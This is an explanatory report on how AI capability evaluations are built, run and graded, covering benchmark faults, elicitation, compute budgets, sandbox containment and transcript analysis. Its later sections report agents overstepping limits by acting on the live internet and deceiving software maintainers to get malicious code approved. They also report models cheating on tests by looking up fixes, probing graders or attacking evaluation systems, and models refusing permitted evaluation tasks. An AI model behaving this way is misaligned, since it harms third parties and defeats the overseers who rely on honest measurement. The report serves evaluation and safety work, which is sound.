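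To prevent contamination, benchmark authors can put their files behind a password or insert a canary string, a distinctive sequence of characters that developers can use to find the files and remove them from training data. The string only works if developers filter for it. A hold-out set, which is kept private, depends less on their cooperation, but outsiders can't check its items for mistakes.

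### Finding faulty items with statistics

Checking thousands of items by hand is slow, so evaluators can use models' results to decide which to check first. On a sound item, strong models should usually do better than weak ones. Suppose six models take a 20-item benchmark. The table shows their results on two of the items, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Model | Score on the other 18 items | Item 7 | Item 12 |
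| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Three of the six models solve each item, so the two items look equally hard. What separates them is the correlation between a model's result on the item, *x*, and its score on the other 18, *s*. With x̄ and s̄ for the averages, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

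Here x̄ is 0.5 for both items and s̄ is 10.5. For item 7, r = 9.5 / √(1.5 × 129.5), or 0.68. For item 12, r = −12.5 / √(1.5 × 129.5), or −0.90, which is negative because the three strongest models fail the item and the three weakest pass. Someone should read item 12, because the answer key may be wrong or the grader may reject a format that stronger models tend to use.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, tried this kind of check on nine benchmarks. Their main test used the tetrachoric correlation, which compares two items at a time. It treats each right or wrong answer as a sign that an underlying score fell above or below a threshold, and estimates how closely the two items' scores are related. They averaged each item's correlations with all the others, picked the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark, and had people review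 them. The reviewers included two medical professionals for the medical questions and a native speaker for a Thai exam.

The method worked best on one of the nine benchmarks, where the reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 flagged items (84%). That rate doesn't measure how many faults the method missed, but it is far higher than random selection would give. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, so a random sample of 50 would contain four or five of them.

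Many of the faults were mundane. One GSM8K question asks for a total price, and the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", the format used in the question. In the Thai exam, a scanning error had turned a seven into a three, which removed the correct option. A safety benchmark tested whether models would write a negative stereotype by asking for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", with "bird" as slang for a woman. Models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds got better scores.

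Such faults can change rankings. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom among the models compared on GSM8K, but second after an earlier team corrected the benchmark.

The method assumes that a single ability drives performance on the whole benchmark. In a safety benchmark that mixed harmful and harmless requests, sound items could correlate negatively because of the trade-off that Desai and colleagues found. The method also needs results from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which is realistic for a public benchmark but rarely for a new, private test of hacking ability. If every model fails an item, its scores don't vary, so the method can't distinguish a very hard item from an impossible one.

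### Auditing SWE-bench and FrontierMath

When scores approach a benchmark's maximum, it matters a great deal whether the unsolved items are hard or impossible. In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the problems were responsible for the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts.

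They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests were so strict that they rejected many working solutions. One test, for instance, required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for, such as fixes for three bugs when the description covered only one. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

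The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, where faulty problems are bound to be more common. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. A model that solved all the others would score 83.6%, barely above the record at the time. The audit would also have missed most problems whose tests are too lenient, because models tend to pass those.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%).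 OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

OpenAI was judging a benchmark on which its own models compete, but an independent audit found similar problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* checked the whole set and found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, because they were ambiguous or their tests accepted too few solutions. This estimate is lower than OpenAI's partly because OpenAI also counted tasks with tests that let incomplete work pass.

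If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could honestly score more than 70%, yet the best public score had reached 80.3%. Lenient tests explain part of the excess. Models may also sometimes guess what a hidden test requires, and they can look up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, describes a study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model. Cursor found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix, from those records or the web, in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model could evidently still solve most of the tasks whose fixes it had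 looked up, although it may have remembered some of them from training.

FrontierMath contained many errors even after expert review. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the problems, Epoch released a new version on 12 June that corrected 135 of the 350 and removed 12. The 42% figure is the share of problems corrected or removed, and a fault in a problem doesn't always change a model's score.

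In January 2026, Epoch found a mistake in the wording of a public problem, according to the older version's change log. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, but the grader had marked them wrong. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the June corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. The old version was therefore still useful for comparing models, but less useful for estimating how much mathematics they could do.

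### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes saturation both to better models and to test data that probably ended up in training sets.

Models can improve quickly on even a very hard benchmark. The original FrontierMath Tier 4 had 50 research-level problems. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o4-mini led in July 2025 with 6.3%, and that most leading models scored zero. Epoch later recorded GPT-5.2 Pro raising the best score from 19% to 31%, and GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%.

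All of these scores come from the 48 unpublished problems in the original version. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, so scores on the new version aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. o4-mini's score of 6.3% means it solved three problems. In the extreme case, if it had also deserved credit for all 12 corrected problems, it would have solved 15 of the 41 remaining unpublished problems, or 37%.

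Evaluators sometimes keep using a benchmark after it stops being informative. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a test of offensive language that could no longer distinguish between versions of GPT by 2023 but was still widely used after 2024.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the familiar kind of reasoning benchmark is obsolete. One example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that is now saturated. Such benchmarks use text-only tasks that are easy to grade, that take an expert several hours at most, and that human experts still do better than AI. New benchmarks will have to give up at least one of these features.

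Epoch's next mathematics benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), consists of 68 problems that nobody has solved. Bloom, a mathematician, chose them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, so the benchmark needs no reference solutions. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. Without reference solutions, nobody can know in advance that a problem is solvable within the budget, which makes a low score harder to interpret.

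### Difficulty, realism, cost and speed

METR advertised for someone who can make good trade-offs between how hard an evaluation is to build, how informative it is and how much effort it takes to run. A task's difficulty and realism both affect how informative it is. A task that every model passes, or every model fails, does little to distinguish between them, and an unrealistic task provides little evidence about the threat.

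SWE-bench took its tasks from real projects, which made it relatively easy to build but didn't make the tasks realistic. As OpenAI points out, programmers wrote the problem reports for colleagues, often during long discussions, and wrote the tests to check one particular change. A programmer who found a report unclear could ask what it meant, but the model has only the report and the code. Much of the work saved on writing tasks later went into checking them. SWE-bench Verified required three reviews of each of 1,699 problems, and the 2026 audit required at least six more for each of 138 problems.

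OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, as in its benchmark GDPval. Keeping the tasks private reduces contamination, and reviewers can give credit for good answers that the task's author didn't anticipate. But people grade more slowly than programs, which is a serious drawback for a team with only a few days to test a model before its release.

Running a benchmark also takes money and time. At $300 per problem, one pass through FrontierMath Erdős could cost $20,400 for each model. For the server task, a team could save time by asking multiple-choice questions about memory limits, which a program can grade in seconds. If the questions are sound, a model that fails them probably can't do the job. If a model passes, the team still has to test it on a server, which takes eight hours.

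## Running the model: elicitation, computing budget and containment

Once the tasks are ready, the team decides what software, tools and computing budget the model will have. These choices can change the result as much as using a different model, so a score measures the model and its setup together.

GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one scaffold, or "harness", and 99.9% with another. The benchmark is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on 3 September 2026, the day Astra launched.

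The "Standard" harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The "Provider Adapter" harness used features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, so the model could build on earlier work.

The two headline scores also used different reasoning settings, "max" for the 62.7% and "high" for the 99.9%. At "max" on both harnesses, Astra scored 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness alone accounted for about 36 percentage points. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". The adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

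Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, had made the same comparison, but its *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair one is 62.7% against 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol also does better with retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

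The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the higher score is a better guide to what Astra's users could get it to do, because any developer can use the features in the adapter.

### Eliciting ability without over-tuning

A malicious user may improve on a benchmark's default scaffold, so safety evaluators try to do the same. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Evaluators can vary the prompt, for example by encouraging the model to break a task into parts. They can also add tools, generate several answers and pick the best, change the scaffold, or have several copies of the model criticise each other's work.

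The protocol is a checklist for making such experiments comparable. Researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They find and fix glaring failures, and report changes that didn't help as well as those that did, so that colleagues don't repeat the work. They also have to keep the test tasks out of the tuning and allow for differences between the tasks in the two sets.

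Suppose a team has 100 hacking tasks and holds out 50 of them. With a basic scaffold, the model solves 30% of each half. The team rewrites the prompt and adds tools until the model solves 60% of the tasks used for tuning, which is the score the team would have reported without a held-out set. On the held-out tasks, the model solves 42%. The elicitation work has therefore gained about 12 percentage points on new tasks, and much of the other 18 points gained on the tuning tasks probably came from fitting the setup to those tasks.

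When a run on the held-out tasks fails, the team has to decide whether to count the failure. Under guidelines proposed by METR (2024), a failure is "spurious" if a bug cut off the instructions or the model refused on ethical grounds. Evaluators should fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. METR includes refusals because a small amount of extra training would probably remove them. A failure is "real", and counts, if the model misunderstood a difficult technical concept.

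Other failures are harder to classify. An agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget. Telling it to hurry would fix the failure on that task but might cause mistakes elsewhere. METR lets evaluators correct such failures on the test tasks, or try to fix them during tuning and then accept any that remain.

This leaves evaluators a lot of discretion, so METR lists warning signs. A much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the test tasks suggests over-tuning. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task may mean that the instructions are ambiguous or the software sometimes crashes. If the total score falls after evaluators exclude or repeat runs, someone may be gaming the test to make the model look less capable. METR also wants evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally to have another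 team try to find one. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

This kind of elicitation addresses what a person could get a model to do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* distinguishes this from the risk that something in the model's ordinary inputs will trigger dangerous behaviour. UK AISI's protocol deals mostly with what people could elicit, and takes into account differences in their skills and resources. An amateur with a laptop may not be able to build or pay for a system of many cooperating agents, so a score that depends on one is more informative about well-funded attackers.

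### How much budget is enough?

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, an agent can use on a task. Until recently, raising the limit often made little difference, because agents lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from mistakes. But in March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, reported that recent models could productively use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual on hacking tasks.

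UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, which can be written as

p(B) ≈ p(B₀) + b × log₂(B/B₀)

Here p is the success rate, B₀ is the starting budget, B is the larger one and b is the gain per doubling. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so b is 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

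At the 50-million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. But evaluators need many runs, and five attempts by each of ten models at 71 tasks would cost about $35,500 at that average.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 20 attempts cost $1 each and one succeeds, the cost per success is $20. If the team spends $5 per attempt instead and eight succeed, it falls to $12.50. If the team spends $10 per attempt and ten succeed, it rises to $20 again, because much of the extra money goes on agents that are hopelessly stuck. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for estimating what an attack would cost. A team that wants to find the upper limit of a model's ability may still need to spend more, since the $10 budget produced two more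 successes than the $5 budget.

UK AISI cautioned that its samples were too small for precise success rates and that hacking might differ from other fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested other fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, running six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many subjects) and HealthBench (medical advice). The table compares the usual published budget, or the top of its range, with the largest budget they tried.

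| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath gain is an imprecise estimate because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. HealthBench scores barely changed despite a budget more than 600 times larger.

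The two programming benchmarks look less sensitive here than in UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a mid-2026 summary of the institute's work on budgets. It reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. The two results are compatible because published tests of these benchmarks use budgets from under 1 million tokens to 7.3 million or 16 million, and a team would miss a lot of performance at the bottom of that range but very little at the top.

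The scoring rule also favoured large budgets. Agents could submit up to 999 answers, and a run counted as a success if any of them was correct. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points when agents were told whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they weren't. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can often see whether a break-in has worked, but someone who asks a hard factual question usually can't tell which of several answers is correct.

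Computing budgets also affect estimates of progress. Evaluators often summarise a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On UK AISI's hacking tasks, the best models had an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

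Tasks that take people longer also tend to take agents more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One of UK AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through, and no model managed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The institute now tests models at several budgets. If the success rate is still rising at the largest one, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

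### Running thousands of sandboxes

Experiments like these need a lot of infrastructure. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment, each of the six models attempted each of 398 tasks ten times, for a total of 23,880 runs. In about half of these (11,880), the agent had a command line and needed a sandbox.

The researchers used one scaffold for all the runs, built in UK AISI's Inspect software. When a run's text passed 130,000 tokens, Inspect replaced the older parts with the model's own summary of them, so the agent could keep working without running out of context. They used a separate model to stop any agent that submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. If a single request to a model took more than 90 minutes, they reran the attempt.

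A common framework makes it easier for colleagues to run and check each other's tests. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues) required the Inspect framework for every evaluation submitted to one of UK AISI's suites. METR has built Hawk, a wrapper for Inspect, to run evaluations in the cloud.

Faults in the evaluation setup can make a model look less capable than it is. METR's guidelines mention runs that stop early because someone set the wrong token limit, sandboxes that accidentally block something the agent needs, and agents that miss a deadline inside the task while waiting for a busy model to respond. Evaluation teams therefore need infrastructure engineers as well as people who understand the tasks. They also have to make many decisions about the setup themselves. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network for AI measurement,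 leaves scaffold design and sandbox configuration to other guides.

### Containing the agent

A sandbox has to protect both the outside world and the organisation's own information from the agent. In April 2026, UK AISI reported an experiment that placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation it was in, inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of the research.

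A much more serious failure followed in July. UK AISI was comparing two simulated networks and ran seven models on them a total of 122 times, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took the two described earlier, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people in the hope of getting it approved. A human maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

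Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). This rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used things an earlier one had left behind.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they didn't break out of their sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. Both choices were common in the field and made sense for elicitation, since a real attacker would have internet access and might get around the filters. But they also removed two of the barriers between a capable agent and the public. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough.

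The task itself may have contributed, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. But other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. UK AISI hadn't given the agents rules for using the internet because such rules hadn't seemed necessary before.

The activity began on 25 July, and UK AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. Staff then stopped the runs within an hour. They had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation that could have blocked the agents sooner.

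Teams can also connect a model to the internet by mistake. Anthropic reported four such incidents in cybersecurity evaluations built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. A written rule against using the internet wouldn't have been enough, because the instructions had led Claude to believe it was in a simulation. The team needed to test that the environment was isolated before the run.

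After its own incident, UK AISI announced finer controls on which parts of the internet agents can reach, and said staff would have to justify granting any access. It also planned live monitoring that can block actions outside the task's scope, and extra checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. On 1 October 2026, it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

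Under tighter controls, an agent that can't download a tool may fail a task that an attacker with the same model would complete. Evaluators can reduce this problem by putting the tools in the sandbox beforehand. They can also simulate the people and organisations an agent might target. UK AISI did this with GPT-6 Astra, and reported in September that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

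## Scoring runs, reading transcripts and detecting cheating

Once the runs are finished, the team has to decide which of them succeeded. The score shows only whether an agent submitted the right flag. An agent can find the flag on the internet instead of solving the task, or fail because it refused to start, so evaluators check both the grader and the transcripts.

### Programs, people and language models as graders

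A program is the cheapest grader and scores the same output the same way every time, but it can only check what its author thought of. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline booking tasks. This can happen when the right response to a customer is to leave the booking alone, because a program that checks only the booking can't distinguish a considered refusal from inaction.

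People are more flexible but slower, and they sometimes disagree. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends one careful person for matters of fact, such as whether a tool call worked, and several people for matters of judgment, such as whether an answer is harmful. Ideally, these people don't know what result the researchers expect.

A language model can apply written guidelines to thousands of long answers, but it may rate longer answers more highly, or answers that it or a similar model wrote. Dubois and colleagues also warn that it sometimes starts doing the task instead of grading it, or reports things that aren't in the transcript. They suggest asking it to explain its verdict before giving a score, and to cite the passages it relied on so that a person can check them. When Caban had three language models answer questions about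 55 research papers and quote a sentence in support of each answer, about 8–10% of the quotations weren't in the papers.

### Agreement beyond chance

Evaluators often check a grader by comparing its verdicts with another grader's. Suppose two graders each pass 90 of the same 100 runs, and their verdicts match on 90 of the 100.

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader A passes | 85 | 5 |
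| Grader A fails | 5 | 5 |

Agreement of 90% sounds good, but two graders who each passed 90% of runs at random would often agree too. They would both pass a run 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of runs. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders actually fill:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

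Here κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. It is so low because, as the table shows, grader B failed only five of the ten runs that grader A failed. If each grader had passed half the runs, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a κ of 0.80.

Cohen's kappa only works when the same two graders mark every run. For three or more graders, Caban recommends Fleiss' kappa if they choose between unordered categories, or Krippendorff's alpha if they use a scale such as 1 to 5. Alpha counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as less serious than one between 1 and 5, and it can be calculated when some ratings are missing. The field has no agreed standard for how high alpha should be, but Caban proposes a minimum of 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company can release a system.

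Caban also cites a preprint by Gurram that compared all three kinds of grader. Two people agreed at a kappa of 0.835. A single language model, GPT-4o mini, reached 0.567, and a panel of three language models reached 0.432. A program that searched the answers for matching text scored 0.049, barely above chance. The ranking could easily differ for flag-hunting tasks, where checking for the right text is nearly enough to grade an answer.

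High agreement between graders doesn't make them right, because they may share a mistake. Similarly, running one language model five times on the same transcript only tests whether it is consistent, because it can make the same mistake every time.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

If people have carefully labelled some of the transcripts, the team can measure a cheaper grader's errors and correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of misbehaving runs that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of clean runs that it does not flag. A grader with a 5% false positive rate has a specificity of 0.95 and will flag about 50 of 1,000 clean runs. If all the runs are clean, a team that reports the grader's output without correction will report a misbehaviour rate of about 5% when the true rate is zero.

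The observed rate combines correct detections with false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the observed rate is 0.05, so the numerator is 0.05 + 0.95 − 1 and the corrected rate is zero. If the same grader catches 80% of real misbehaviour and flags 120 of another 1,000 runs, the corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 9.3%. That means about 93 of the runs contain misbehaviour. The grader caught about 75 of them, and its other 45 flags are false alarms.

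The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. If the 5% false-positive rate comes from the grader flagging five of 100 clean transcripts, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The corrected rate in the second example would then range from about 13% down to 1%. For rare misbehaviour, a team may therefore learn more from labelling extra clean transcripts than from running the model again.

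This formula also assumes that the grader makes the same errors about every model, which isn't true of a grader that favours its own company's models. In July 2025, UK AISI published *LLM judges on trial*, a statistical framework for this problem. As UK AISI's *Science of Evaluations* describes it, the framework can assess how reliable the graders are while also answering the study's main question. It uses generalised linear models, which explain each score as a sum of separate effects. A simple version would be

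score = baseline + effect of the tested model + effect of the grader + effect of that pairing

Suppose people give models A and B an average of 6.0 out of 10 each. A language-model grader from the company that made A gives A 7.5 and B 6.5. The grader scores B half a point higher than people do, and A one and a half points higher. The extra point is its bias towards A. Someone who saw only the grader's scores would conclude that A was one point better, although people rated the two models equally. Fitting all the scores in one statistical model also lets analysts estimate how uncertain each effect is and add a term for answer length.

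### Do errors compound?

Grading is only one of the stages at which an agent evaluation can go wrong. Caban argued in August 2026 that errors at three of them multiply: generating the tasks, simulating the users or the environment, and judging the result. If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the validity of each stage on a scale from 0 to 1, then

V(total) ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

For example, stages with validities of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75 would give an overall validity of at most 0.42, but a team that validated only its grader might report 0.75.

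Graders cannot fix some faults in an evaluation, such as simulated users who behave unlike real ones. In one study that Caban cites, agents' success rates on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Graders could agree perfectly about those conversations even if real customers would have behaved differently.

The exact product is harder to defend. Caban calls the bound a heuristic and assumes that the stages fail independently. Suppose, from the figures above, that faults spoil 30, 20 and 25 of every 100 runs. Then 70 good runs remain if the faults overlap as much as possible, but only 25 if they never overlap. The three figures are also different kinds of statistic, so their product isn't literally a share of valid runs. For the benchmarks Caban examined, nobody had published the data needed to calculate V₃. Most of them use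 a single fixed scoring rule, and no one had compared the one partial language-model grader with human graders.

Caban's more secure finding is that 26 of 55 papers on agent evaluation reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so the share across the field may be lower.

### Reading transcripts step by step

Evaluators read transcripts to find out why an agent failed, which a pass rate doesn't show even when the grader is perfect. They use software to search the transcripts they don't have time to read. UK AISI and Meridian Labs built an open-source tool for this called Inspect Scout. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, from early 2026, divides the work into seven stages. In the full guide, Dubois and colleagues illustrate the stages with 40 hacking puzzles from the benchmark Cybench,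 on which a model had done unexpectedly badly.

The first stage is to define the purpose, which here was to find out whether the low score could be trusted. The second is to organise the transcripts. The researchers removed empty and incomplete runs and checked that every model had the same number of attempts.

In the third stage, someone reads a sample of the transcripts. Good candidates include runs that hit a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved a hard task but failed an easy one. In this case, the researchers found that the agent sometimes declined to take key steps because they were "too dangerous", or gave up halfway. In the fourth stage, they used this finding to refine their question to whether refusals were causing the failures.

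The fifth stage is to design a scanner, which is a program or language model that looks for a particular feature in every transcript. The researchers had tried searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but this missed refusals worded differently. They therefore gave a language model four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal without ever attempting the task. It had to read whole transcripts, because a model might refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, the scanner sometimes tried to continue the puzzle in the transcript instead of classifying it, so the researchers clarified its instructions.

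Next, the team has to validate the scanner against human labels. The sample has to include transcripts in which the scanner found nothing, because checking only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but not misses. The last stage is to act on the results. If the scanner finds many refusals, the team might change the prompt and run the test again. If it finds agents calling tools that aren't installed, the team can install them.

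UK AISI's early case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, shows why a pass rate alone can mislead. The researchers plotted the lengths of their 6,390 transcripts and noticed that about 30% of those from one anonymised model, B4, were roughly 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were a variant of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually submitted this apology through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Suppose a model like this solved 14% of all its attempts but never engaged with 30% of them. It would have solved 20% of the attempts it engaged with, and even that figure could mislead if it refused harder tasks more often.

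Other models failed in less obvious ways. Some stopped using their tools and wrote long messages of resignation, one of which began "My dearest friend". The researchers had set reasoning to "high", but one developer's reasoning models hardly used it. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that the team ran its language-model scans on only some of the transcripts and assumed the results were accurate, so the figures for resignation are rougher than the count of B4's apologies.

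A single run can now be too long for anyone to read in full. UK AISI released another tool, Transect, in autumn 2026 to help evaluators navigate such runs. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the tool on an agent that had to write a machine learning paper from a research brief. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, launched 79 sub-agents and generated about 13 million tokens.

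Transect puts everything on one timeline and links each event to its place in the transcript. Some scanners extract facts from the records, such as when a person messaged the agent or how many tokens the agent used. Others have a language model label what the agent was doing. Here, Opus 4.7 itself labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, choosing each time from ten research activities or "other". All five labels matched for 81.7% of the outputs.

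The scanner labelled only two outputs "hypothesising". Writing and reviewing the manuscript took about three quarters of the tokens used for new work, while coming up with solutions took about 22,000 tokens. Pilditch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have done little hypothesising, or that the scanner may have missed it because each output could have only one label. The repeated labels show only that the grader was consistent, so human experts would have to label a sample independently to determine which explanation is right.

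Other checks needed no judgment about what the agent was doing. The researchers searched three scholarly databases for the references and confirmed 20 of the agent's 46, compared with 60 of the 69 in the human-written paper that the brief was based on. The unconfirmed references give a reviewer a short list to check, though a missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented the reference.

### How often models cheat

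UK AISI says a model cheats when it breaks a task's rules or goes outside the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not it intends to deceive. In July 2026, the institute reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the cheating rates for the five models tested.

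| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't part of the task, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. In one case, after a setup mistake had made the task impossible, the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

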